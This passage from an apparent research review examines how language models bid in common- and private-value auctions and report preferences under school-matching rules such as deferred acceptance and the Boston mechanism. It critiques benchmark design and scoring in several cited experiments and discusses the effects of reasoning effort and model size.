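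In Shah and colleagues' version, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 to $29. Each of three bidders sees a signal, which is the true value plus an error of up to $20 in either direction, and the instructions state both ranges. The largest of the three errors averages $10, so if all three bid their signals, the winner's bid would be about $10 above the true value on average.

A bidder with a signal of $45 can tell that the item is worth between $25 and $29, because the error is at most $20 and nothing in this auction is worth more than $29. All values in that range are equally likely, so the item is worth $27 on average. If she bids more than $29 in a first-price auction and wins, she will lose money.

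She should then consider what she would learn from winning. If higher signals lead to higher bids, she wins only when both rivals have signals below $45, which is slightly more likely when the true value is low. This lowers her estimate from $27.00 to $26.93.

The correction for the winner's curse is surprisingly small, at seven cents, because the errors are so large compared with the range of true values. Any signal between $9 and $40 is equally compatible with every value from $20 to $29, so a bidder who sees $12 and a bidder who sees $38 should both start from an estimate of $24.50. More than three quarters of all signals fall in this range. Winning matters a little more in this range, but for a signal of $30 it still lowers the estimate by only about 50 cents.

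The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model uses the stated range of values. It hardly tests the reasoning people find difficult, which is working out what winning implies about other bidders' signals.

### What the common-value scores measure

All five models scored much worse than theory in this setting, including the reasoning model.

| Bidder | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
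|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| People (reconstructed) | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini's deviation is about half of GPT-4o's under first-price rules and a little over a third under second-price rules. The table suggests that reasoning training helps but leaves a substantial error that was absent with private values, though there are two reasons to doubt this interpretation.

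The samples are small. Every model has 29 or 30 observations in each column except GPT-4o, which has more than 90. Shah and colleagues count these observations as bids in one table and as auctions in another. GPT-4o's first-price error fell from 60.0% to 39.0% and 42.9% when they changed its temperature, with 30 observations each time. Its error could therefore exceed GPT-5-mini's by 30 percentage points or by fewer than 10.

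The benchmark is a bigger problem. The main text of the paper describes it as based on profits. An appendix instead says that deviations are computed on bids, and scales them by the range of theoretical bids, not by their average. For first-price auctions it uses an equilibrium formula from earlier laboratory work:

*b* = *x* − *ε* + *Y*, where *Y* = [2*ε*/(*n* + 1)] × exp[−(*n*/2*ε*)(*x* − *L* − *ε*)]

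Here *x* is the signal, *ε* the largest possible error and *L* the lowest possible value. The formula is valid only for signals inside the range of values and at least *ε* from both ends. No signal meets this condition in Shah and colleagues' setup, where *ε* is $20 and the range is only $9 wide. The item is worth at most $29, but the formula gives a bid of $31.87 for a signal of $45 and $44.82 for a signal of $20.

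For second-price auctions, the appendix appears to set the theoretical bid equal to the signal. But bidding one's signal is the mistake that causes the winner's curse, so a model that made it every time would receive zero, the best possible score.

If the main text is right and the scores reflect profits, GPT-5-mini came closer than GPT-4o to what theory predicts. If Shah and colleagues instead applied the appendix's formulas to the models' bids, a sensible bidder would have a high deviation, and some or all of the 30.2% may be correct play. The scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5-mini bids badly under common values, and only slightly stronger evidence that it bids better than the other models.

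Shah and colleagues report what the winner earned when four to seven copies of GPT-4o bid for a common-value item. These profits can be interpreted without comparing them to a theoretical bid.

| Number of bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who gained | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
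| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

This is a clear winner's curse, and it grows with the number of bidders, as it does for people. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, winners lost an average of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The highest signal tends to be more extreme when there are more bidders. If errors again ranged up to $20 in either direction, the highest signal would exceed the true value by an average of $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. GPT-4o's losses are much smaller than these overestimates, so it must have discounted its signals considerably, though not enough. Second-price rules reduce the curse because the price depends on the second-highest bid, which usually comes from a less extreme signal.

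Shah and colleagues report these profits only for GPT-4o. The same table for GPT-5-mini would show whether a reasoning model still suffers from the winner's curse in this auction, which can't be determined from GPT-5-mini's scaled deviation.

### Playing against cursed bidders

A 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel used a simpler auction that isolates the reasoning the $20-to-$29 design barely tests. Two people each saw a number between 1 and 4, then bid under second-price rules for an item that was worth the sum of the two numbers to either of them. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses this experiment.

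The equilibrium bid is 2*x*, where *x* is the bidder's own number. A small change in a bid affects who wins only when the two bids are close. If both people use the same strategy, their numbers are then close too, so the item is worth about 2*x*. A tempting alternative is to bid *x* + 2.5, adding the average of the other person's number to one's own. If both people do this, someone with a 2 beats someone with a 1.5 and pays 4 for something worth 3.5. She wins only when the other number is lower than hers, but she has bid as if it were average.

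Inexperienced participants bid about 1.13*x* + 2.64 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the tempting strategy and clearly different from the equilibrium. As they gained experience, their bids moved towards the equilibrium, to 1.34*x* + 1.99, but stayed well short of it.

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin built a general theory of this mistake. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) describes their theory, in which bidders correctly predict how often rivals will make each bid but wholly or partly ignore that those bids depend on what the rivals know. A single number, which is zero for fully rational bidders, measures how much of this connection they miss. Bidders can suffer the winner's curse when the number is above zero.

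*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports common-value auctions in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek competed with programs that stood in for human bidders. Some of these programs simulated people, and others followed the equilibrium strategy. Both language models deviated systematically from equilibrium. When valuations were high, they shaded their bids somewhat but still bid too aggressively and suffered the winner's curse. When valuations were low, they made little allowance for the chance that their estimates were too low. Feedback on past auctions reduced the curse, whereas GPT-4o didn't improve with feedback in Shah and colleagues' private-value auctions.

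The paper's most important finding for auction design is that the equilibrium strategy may no longer be the best response to language models, especially when they bid aggressively. Larger auctions and more uncertain valuations made this worse. In Avery and Kagel's auction, for example, suppose the rival always bids 2.5 more than his number, *y*. When the other bidder, whose number is *x*, wins, she pays *y* + 2.5 for something worth *x* + *y*, so her profit is *x* − 2.5 regardless of *y*. If her number is 2, the equilibrium bid of 4 sometimes wins, and she loses 0.5 each time it does. If her number is 3, she would earn 0.5 from every win, but the equilibrium bid of 6 doesn't always win. Her best response is to bid high enough to win for certain when her number is above 2.5, and low enough never to win when it is below.

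With private values, by contrast, shading bids by a third was still the best reply even to rivals who overbid by a constant fraction. Under common values, a rival's mistake also changes what a bidder can infer from beating him. A reasoning model that always plays the equilibrium could therefore lose money to weaker models, and a near-rational one would have to work out how its rivals actually bid. The names ChatGPT and DeepSeek each cover both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so these results don't show which kind makes the mistake.

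### Harder inference or thinner textbook coverage

GPT-5-mini's scores suggest that it bids worse under common values. If it does, one explanation is that the inference is harder, because the model has to draw conclusions from winning before it has won. More reasoning training or thinking time might then fix the problem. Another explanation is that the model depends on recall, and its training text contains the answer to the uniform private-value auction many times but probably never the answer to an auction with these particular ranges. In that case, it could fail in any unfamiliar auction, including simple ones.

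In Shah and colleagues' design, winning changes the estimate very little, so the design gives little support to the first explanation. Comparing two stated ranges should be easy for a model that can derive an equilibrium. GPT-5 mini bid correctly in the reworded second-price auction that misled Claude Sonnet 5. This is some evidence against pure recall, but only for an auction with a dominant strategy.

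Three further tests would separate the explanations better.

| Test | Result if inference is the obstacle | Result if recall is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction with private values from an uneven distribution | Accurate bids | Large errors |
| Common-value auction in which the instructions give the item's average value if one wins | Errors mostly disappear | Errors mostly remain |
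| Avery and Kagel's auction, once in its usual form and once disguised | Errors in both | Errors mainly in the disguised form |

The first test would change the standard problem slightly by making high values more common, so that the chance of a value below *v* is (*v*/49)². The general rule in *Open vs. Sealed* then gives an equilibrium bid of 80% of value with three bidders, or $24 for a value of $30. A model that recites the textbook formula would bid $20. A bidder would still learn nothing about their own value from winning, so the winner's curse could not explain an error here.

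A fair test of whether bidders account for what winning implies also needs a wider range of true values. If values ran from $100 to $300, with signal errors of up to $20 as before, a bidder with a signal of $200 should estimate the value at $200 before considering her rivals and at $190 if she has the highest of three signals. Ignoring what winning implies would then cost her about $10 instead of seven cents, and researchers could see the loss in the winners' profits.

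## Reporting preferences in matching

Matching procedures usually have no prices, so participants can act strategically only through how they rank their options. Some procedures reward honest rankings and others reward false ones, so researchers can check whether a model changes its ranking when the procedure changes.

### One market under two rules

Take three students and three schools with one seat each. A school's priority order decides who gets the seat if several students want it.

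| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 prefers | a | b | c |
| Student 2 prefers | a | b | c |
| Student 3 prefers | b | a | c |
| School a's priority | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| School b's priority | 2 | 1 | 3 |

School c's priority doesn't matter here, because it never has more than one applicant.

Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final. If all three students are honest, it works as follows.

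1. Students 1 and 2 apply to a, and student 3 applies to b. School a accepts student 1, who has the higher priority, and b accepts student 3, its only applicant.
2. Student 2 applies to b, where she has the top priority, but b is already full.
3. Student 2 applies to c and gets in.

Student 2 can avoid this by ranking b first. School b then has two applicants in the first round and accepts her, and student 3 ends up at c.

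David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed deferred acceptance in 1962. Its acceptances are tentative, so a school can drop a student when one with higher priority applies (*Trade-offs in School Choice*, 2014). The steps below use the same honest lists.

1. School a holds student 1 and rejects student 2. School b holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to b, which holds her and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to a, which keeps student 1 and rejects him.
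4. Student 3 applies to c. Every student now has a place, and the tentative places become final.

Student 2 gets b without lying. The table shows what each of her possible lists would bring if the other two students are honest.

| Student 2's list | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (the truth) | c | b |
| b, a, c or b, c, a | b | b |
| a, c, b | c | c |
| Any list with c first | c | c |

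Under deferred acceptance, being rejected by school a does not hurt student 2's chances at school b, because her priority at b counts as much in the second round as in the first. Students can therefore safely rank first a school they are unlikely to get into. Reporting their true preferences is a dominant strategy for them under any school priorities.

Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that the Boston mechanism is popular because it focuses on reported first choices. In the example, if all the students list their preferences honestly, two get their first choice. If student 2 lies, two students still get the school at the top of their list, but only student 1 gets a true favourite. An official who saw only the lists would think the rule had worked equally well in both cases.

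### Three other rules

Random serial dictatorship puts the students in a random order and gives each in turn the remaining school they ranked highest. It ignores the schools' priorities. A student's list doesn't affect her place in the order or which schools are left when her turn comes, so she has no reason to lie about her preferences.

The other two rules address a weakness of deferred acceptance, which a second market illustrates.

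| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 prefers | a | b | c |
| Student 2 prefers | b | a | c |
| Student 3 prefers | b | c | a |
| School a's priority | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| School b's priority | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Here deferred acceptance sends student 1 to b and student 2 to a, although both would gain by swapping. School b first holds student 3 and rejects student 2, who then applies to a and displaces student 1. Student 1 then applies to b and displaces student 3, who ends up at c. Student 3 gains nothing by applying to b, but his application keeps the other two out of their favourite schools.

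Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. At least one loop always forms, and each student in a loop gets the school they point to. The procedure repeats until everyone has a place. In this market, student 1 points to a, a points to student 2, student 2 points to b, and b points back to student 1. Both students get their first choice, and student 3 then gets c. The procedure is strategy-proof, though this is hard to see from the description.

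The economist Onur Kesten devised efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which runs deferred acceptance and then looks for interruptions like student 3's. A student interrupts if a school holds them, rejects someone else in the meantime, and later rejects them too. The rule deletes that school from the interrupting student's list and runs deferred acceptance again. With b removed from student 3's list, the first two students get their favourites and student 3 still gets c.

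In some markets, this adjustment lets a student get a better school by lying. Suppose student 1's true order is a, c, b. If she reports it, student 2 takes a from her as before, and she goes to c. School b keeps student 3, so there is no interruption to remove. If she reports a, b, c instead, the market becomes the one in the table. Ranking b second causes an interruption, the rule removes it, and she gets a.

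The lie is risky because if student 2's favourite were a, lying would leave student 1 with b, her last choice, whereas honesty would get her c. To know whether lying would help her, she has to work through the whole procedure with everyone's lists. By contrast, student 2's lie under the Boston mechanism required knowing only that a was out of reach and that b would fill up.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested all five rules with language models. The table gives the paper's summary of the theory. The first two properties assume honest lists. A matching is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got, and efficient if no student could do better without another doing worse.

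| Rule | Stable | Efficient for students | Strategy-proof for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | In a weaker sense | Yes | In a weaker sense |
| Boston mechanism | No | Yes | No |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | Yes, once the order is drawn | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | No | Yes | Yes |

### Truth-telling by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

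In each of Hoshino and colleagues' markets, five copies of a model submitted rankings of five places. Each copy was given everyone's preferences and priorities, which made it as easy as possible to find a false ranking that would get it a better place. Each model went through 100 trials of every combination of five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), so the two models together submitted 15,000 rankings under each rule.

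The prompts explained each procedure without naming it or saying that honesty was optimal. For deferred acceptance and its adjusted version, Hoshino and colleagues used the instructions from Claudia Cerrone and colleagues' experiment with human participants.

| Rule | Truth-telling, models | Truth-telling, people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | about 70% |
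| Random serial dictatorship | 99% to 100% | 40% to 60% |

The first two rows cover only the two sets of preferences in which someone can gain by lying under the adjusted rule. The human figures for serial dictatorship come from other experiments with different instructions, which makes that comparison less exact.

The models reported their preferences more truthfully than people did under all three rules. People were more truthful under the adjusted rule than under plain deferred acceptance, although only the plain version is strategy-proof. The models were more truthful under the plain version, as theory predicts. Hoshino and colleagues had also expected the models to misreport more than people under the adjusted rule, but the models misreported less.

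Models sometimes misreported their preferences even when the matching rule was strategy-proof. Gemini's truth-telling rate under top trading cycles was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the adjusted rule, while GPT-5.2 usually showed the opposite pattern. Top trading cycles always produces an efficient matching from truthful lists, but because of false reports, fewer than half of the matchings were efficient in some of the job-market conditions. Serial dictatorship produced an efficient matching in at least 99% of trials in every condition.

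Under deferred acceptance, its adjusted version and top trading cycles, GPT-5.2 reported preferences less honestly when the participants were job seekers and companies than when they were families and schools, even though the setting doesn't change the best report. Wording had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 5 in the second-price auction.

We can learn little about reasoning from these results. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none", so it did no extended thinking before it answered. They list no limit on thinking for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which thinks by default, so it may well have done so here. The two models also come from different companies, so the gap between them under top trading cycles can't be attributed to thinking time.

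GPT-5.2's results show that a recent model can report its preferences honestly most of the time without extended thinking. Reasoning training may still have helped, because turning off a model's thinking doesn't undo its training. Recall may also have helped, since the models' written thoughts sometimes included the mechanism's name or a reference to dominant strategies, and the prompts contained neither.

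### When lying paid

A model might have a high truth-telling rate only because it copies the ranking in its prompt, and people may do something similar. The registration of an experiment called *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* notes that honest reports can be "a focal default" rather than a sign of understanding. The experiment therefore includes a reversed version of deferred acceptance to cover cases where honesty isn't optimal.

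The models misreported their preferences far more often under the Boston mechanism than under any other rule, so they weren't just copying their rankings. Those that misreported often got a place they preferred. By contrast, the weaker models in the auction experiments bid much the same way under three different payment rules.

People also misreport their preferences under the Boston mechanism. Chen and Sonmez (2006) found a high rate of misreporting in the laboratory and less efficient matchings than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. According to Hoshino and colleagues, Featherstone and Niederle's subjects often avoided honest reports but failed to find the best false ones, even with practice.

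The models lied less under the adjusted rule, and their lies often backfired. Few lies got them a better place, even in the two markets where a profitable lie existed. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the procedure or overthought it. The example above suggests that this rule is harder to exploit because a liar has to predict both a chain of rejections and what happens when the rule removes the chain's cause.

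Hoshino and colleagues take the lower honesty under the adjusted rule as a sign of the models' strategic ability. However, the frequent losses suggest that the models could detect that lying might help them but often failed to find a lie that did. A model that can't find such a lie would do better to be honest, so the 13% of false reports were partly failures of rationality.

To judge who gained, Hoshino and colleagues compared each model's place with the one it would have received if everyone had been honest, which mixes the effect of its own lie with the effects of everyone else's. In the first market, suppose student 2 lies under the Boston mechanism and student 3 submits b, c, a instead of b, a, c. Student 3 gets c, whereas he would have got b if everyone had been honest. He loses b because of student 2's lie, and would have got c even with an honest list, but the comparison makes it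 look as if his own lie hurt him.

To find the effect of one lie, researchers should keep the other lists fixed and change only that one. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, propose such a test for voting. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast and records which ones would have brought a better winner. It can then distinguish four responses:

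- The model finds a profitable lie.
- It lies when a profitable lie exists, but picks one that doesn't help.
- It votes honestly and misses the opportunity.
- It lies when no lie could have helped.

Their paper describes the design, with 600 elections, but reports no results for language models. The same check would be easy in matching, because five places can be ranked in only 120 ways and a program could run the procedure once for each list. Under deferred acceptance, every lie would fall into the last category.

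### Older models and the fear of rejection

Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested deferred acceptance on the same four older models they used in their main auction experiments. Each market had four students and four schools with one seat each. Each model saw its own ranking, its priority at each school and a list of the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. It then submitted a full ranking. Zhu and colleagues aimed for 50 markets per condition, for up to 200 rankings from each model.

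Error is the share of school pairs that a submitted ranking put in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent schools in the ranking gives an error of about 17%. The average error was 4.2%. It was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 2.6% for Gemma 3 27B, 5.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 7.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Hoshino and colleagues instead measured the share of lists that were exactly right. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey, calls this strict truth-telling. Weak truth-telling requires only that a student list schools in their true order and prefer them to those left off. The two experiments can still be roughly compared. Every false ranking of four schools has at least one of its six pairs in the wrong order, so an average error of 4.2% means that at most about 25% of the rankings were false. For GPT-4o, at most 6% were false, so its truth-telling rate was at least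 94%.

At least in this smaller market, with less information about others, GPT-4o therefore reported its preferences about as truthfully as the 2025 models did in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment. Deferred acceptance gives a better model little opportunity to outperform a weaker one.

Zhu and colleagues then added different pieces of text to the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error | Maximum share of false rankings |
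|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 25% |
| Says that rejections do no harm | 0.2% | 1% |
| Lays out what follows acceptance or rejection | 1.7% | 10% |
| Asks the model to think one rejection ahead | 7.8% | 47% |
| Asks it to think two rejections ahead | 5.1% | 31% |
| Asks what the other students will do | 5.1% | 31% |
| Asks what the others expect the model to do | 9.1% | 55% |

The most effective text began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and described a ranking as affecting only the order in which schools consider a student. The two rules in the first example differ on this point, since student 2's rejection by a kept her from getting a place at b under the Boston mechanism but not under deferred acceptance. The models may have been avoiding popular schools to prevent such a loss.

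People respond to similar help. In *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, Hermstrüwer (2019) told applicants which strategy was best for them. This increased truth-telling under deferred acceptance but did not change how many applicants adopted the equilibrium strategy under the Boston mechanism.

The models may have improved because they trusted the added sentence, without understanding the rule. Researchers could test this by adding the same sentence to a description of the Boston mechanism, where it would be false. A model that relied on the description would still misreport its preferences when that would get it a better match.

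Prompts that asked for more strategic thinking made rankings worse on average. When models were told to think one rejection ahead, Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulating the rounds leads a model to produce reasons against ranking honestly without enabling it to work out whether those reasons are sound. But the prompt also included the question "Does this affect how you should rank schools?", which hints that the answer is yes. That hint may have caused the extra errors instead of the added thinking, so these results are weak evidence of how longer reasoning would affect rankings.

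### The sequential version and its misleading zero

Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of deferred acceptance in which students make one decision at a time. A student with top priority at a remaining school answers whether that school is their favourite among those left. If they say yes, they get it at once. Otherwise, the questions continue. With the priorities in this experiment, this version is obviously strategy-proof, like the clock auction.

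The recorded ranking error was zero for all four models because of how the program calculated the score, so the zeros don't show that the models stopped making errors. Suppose a student's true order is y, w, z, and she wrongly denies that y is her favourite and later accepts w. The record then contains only w. A single school can't be in the wrong order, so the program scored every such case as zero.

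Zhu and colleagues therefore went back to the logs and checked each answer against the student's true preferences at that point.

| Model | Decisions checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 194 | 16 | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 210 | 3 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 188 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 179 | 0 | 0% |

In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude rejected the school ranked first in the preference order it was given. The question was easy because the prompt included the full order.

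These rates can't be compared directly with the ranking errors, because they count wrong decisions rather than wrongly ordered pairs, so the results don't clearly show that the sequential version helped Claude. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, which made some errors in its full rankings and none in the sequential version, though it also had fewer chances to make one. The clock auction helped the same models much more clearly.

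### The missing test of reasoning

No study appears to have tested whether the amount of reasoning, reasoning training, or model size within one family affects how honestly a model reports its preferences in matching. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models only in auctions.

The closest evidence comes from a different task, in which the model receives everyone's preferences and must find the matching itself. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 369 college-admission problems with 5 to 20 students. The two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and GPT-oss 120B, did far better than the other four at respecting capacities, finding stable matchings, and finding the stable matching that is best for students.

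Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, found a similar gap. Models without reasoning training couldn't produce stable matchings even with 10 participants on each side. Reasoning models usually could, but they did much worse with 50. When preferences were random, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 8% of the markets of that size, and the other models solved none.

The experiment allows a rough before-and-after comparison of reasoning training, because it included both Llama-3.3-70B and a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on examples of its own model's reasoning. In small and medium-sized markets, the trained version's unstable matchings were closer to stability than those of the models without reasoning training, but in the largest markets they were further from it. Size alone didn't explain success either, since QwQ 32B, with fewer than half as many parameters,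 beat the DeepSeek version of Llama.

A student who knows that honesty is optimal under deferred acceptance doesn't have to predict the matching, while a student looking for a profitable lie under the adjusted rule has to predict it for several possible lists. Reasoning training should therefore have little effect on reports under deferred acceptance, where GPT-4o was already almost always honest, and a larger effect under the adjusted rule. With complete information and only five participants on each side, a reasoning model could probably find many of the lies that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong.

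Hoshino and colleagues' setup would make this easy to test, because researchers can change GPT-5.2's reasoning effort. They could run the same markets with reasoning off and on, and check every possible list to see which lies helped. If reasoning makes the model more rational, it should lie less often when no lie can help and more successfully when one can. The overall truth-telling rate under the adjusted rule could then rise or fall, depending on how many of the markets are ones where a lie can help.

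## Separating the effects of size, training and thinking time

The models that bid closest to theory in the auction experiments were newer than most of the others, and probably also had more reasoning training and thought for longer before bidding. Several researchers have now varied only thinking time, but fewer have isolated the effect of size, and very few have isolated that of reinforcement learning.

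### Why more models don't settle the question

Shah and colleagues tested five models. Testing fifty would help separate the effects of newness, reasoning training and thinking time only if these varied independently, which they rarely do among commercial models.

Release date is a poor guide to a model's strength. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, through the same repeated auctions with the same settings. Opus 4.7 earned little more than a third of the profit that Opus 4.6 did.

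Settings also make models harder to compare. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that testing each model at one setting compares configured models, which can differ in provider, architecture and reasoning mode all at once. Anthropic's customers, for example, choose "thinking" and "effort" separately. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 both run at high effort, but Sonnet 5 adjusts how much it thinks, while Opus 4.6 has thinking off. Comparing them at these defaults would mix a difference between models with a difference in thinking.

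Reasoning training usually makes a model think for longer, so a model that bids better afterwards may have learned something about auctions or may just have had time to finish its calculations. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the model before and after training at the same number of tokens. It is much easier to vary only the thinking of a single model, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) does for a game that calls for randomising.

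### Thinking time in a simple bidding task

Khaleti and colleagues designed a task so simple that a calculator can solve it. The model sees its private value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The winner pays their own bid, so the best choice is the bid with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = chance of winning × (value − bid)

Here is an invented menu for a bidder with a value of $100.

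| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20% | $12.00 |
| $50 | 45% | $22.50 |
| $60 | 60% | $24.00 |
| $70 | 75% | $22.50 |
| $80 | 90% | $18.00 |

The right answer is $60. The model doesn't have to predict its rivals or work out an equilibrium, because the chances of winning already reflect the competition. Khaleti and colleagues took those chances from the closing prices of eBay auctions for Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches and built a second set from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market.

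The study tested six open reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 216 menus from each market, showing every menu in three different orders. It controlled thinking time by preventing the model from finishing until it had written an exact number of tokens, then asking for its choice. Only the thinking changed, because the model and menu stayed the same.

A bid's score is its expected profit divided by that of the best bid on the menu, using auctions held back from the estimates. On the eBay menus the calculator scores 0.981, because the estimates are slightly off, and random choice scores 0.711. The main measure is the "gap recovered", the share of the calculator's lead that thinking closes:

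gap recovered = (score with thinking − score without) ÷ (calculator's score − score without)

DeepSeek-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 0.775 without thinking and 0.950 with 768 tokens of thinking. This gain of 0.175 was 85% of the possible 0.206.

| Gap recovered, eBay | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 768 tokens | Free to stop, up to 1,024 | Free to stop, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
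| DeepSeek-8B | −9% | 30% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15% | 17% | 42% | 49% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 50% | 72% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 28% | 66% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 36% | 72% | 89% | 100% |
| Granite-8B | 3% | 56% | 65% | 72% | not run |

The first 256 thinking tokens helped very little, and most of the benefit came after that. A model has to calculate every profit before it can compare them, so a half-finished list is of little use. DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models typically needed 544 to 840 tokens to evaluate all seven options. When they completed the list between 512 and 768 tokens, they chose correctly 84% to 89% of the time.

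With up to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models came within 0.3% of the calculator's score, so they were near-rational. They typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens, which cost about one cent or less per decision. Even on the least valuable menu, the best bid had an expected profit of $1.75, so limiting the models' thinking lost more money than it saved.

The gap recovered probably overstates what thinking adds, because its baseline is a reasoning model that has to answer without reasoning. In that condition, five of the six models did worse than random choice on the AuctionNet menus. A model of the same size trained to answer directly might score higher. Stopping a model after 256 tokens also interrupts a longer calculation, and the model might do better if it could plan a short one.

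Results on AuctionNet were similar, with 24% to 92% of the gap recovered at 768 tokens. However, each market had only three products, and when Khaleti and colleagues accounted for this, the plausible range for Phi-4-mini on eBay widened from 34–50% to 10–59%.

### Knowing the best bid and choosing another

Khaleti and colleagues used a program to read each model's reasoning and sort its wrong answers at 768 tokens into four kinds. The table shows how much of the remaining eBay gap each kind explains.

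| Model | Never evaluated the best bid | Miscalculated | Ran out of tokens after ranking it first | Passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Granite-8B | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |

A model passes over the best bid when it evaluates every option, calculates the highest figure for the best bid, and still chooses another. In the invented menu, it would write $24.00 beside the $60 bid and $18.00 beside the $80 bid, then choose $80.

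For Phi-4-mini, much of this failure came from how the experiment collected answers. Khaleti and colleagues asked for a choice without first inserting the marker that ends the model's reasoning. When they inserted it, the share of the gap recovered rose from 42% to 84%. Granite-8B recovered only 58% with the marker in place, and 55% when it was free to stop reasoning by itself.

Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of the gap for every model except Granite-8B, and at most 17% even when Khaleti and colleagues counted every doubtful figure as an error.

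The highest bid on the menu was also overrepresented among the wrong answers. It made up 40% to 48% of wrong answers for DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, compared with about 18% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The options were in random order, so the bid's position in the list can't explain this. These models seem to favour the option most likely to win, even though it leaves the least profit.

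The tendency to choose the highest bid reduces profit when the winner pays their own bid. At 768 tokens, wrong answers cost the six models 7% to 17% of the profit the calculator would have earned, and choosing the highest bid caused more than half of that loss for DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models. Sellers gain from this mistake, so a platform that earns money from bids has little reason to correct it. With enough tokens, however, these four models made almost no costly errors of any kind.

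Asking for more careful work could make results worse. When Khaleti and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to finish by listing every option's profit and choosing the largest, the gap recovered at 768 tokens fell by 22 percentage points, mainly because the longer lists no longer fitted. Checking the bids afterwards worked better. A program compared each bid with the figures in the model's reasoning and substituted the calculator's bid when they disagreed, which raised the gap recovered from 42–85% to 84–100%.

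### Size within one family

The three Qwen3 models, in order of size, recovered 72%, 66% and 72% of the gap at 768 tokens, and all three recovered 100% with the larger allowance. On these figures, more than tripling the number of parameters within one model family made no difference.

Larger models did slightly better once the end-of-reasoning marker was in place. From smallest to largest, the models recovered 72%, 77% and 86% on eBay, and 81%, 82% and 94% on AuctionNet. When free to stop, the largest model also used fewer thinking tokens, with a median of 980 on eBay against 1,390 for the smallest. Size and thinking time can therefore partly replace each other in this task. On the hardware used, a typical decision still cost less with the smallest model, at roughly 0.4 cents against about 1 cent for the largest.

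These results can't show whether size matters in harder auctions, where a larger model might be much better at predicting rivals or allowing for the winner's curse. All three models are small and have reasoning training, and a model can't improve on this task once it can finish a short list of multiplications.

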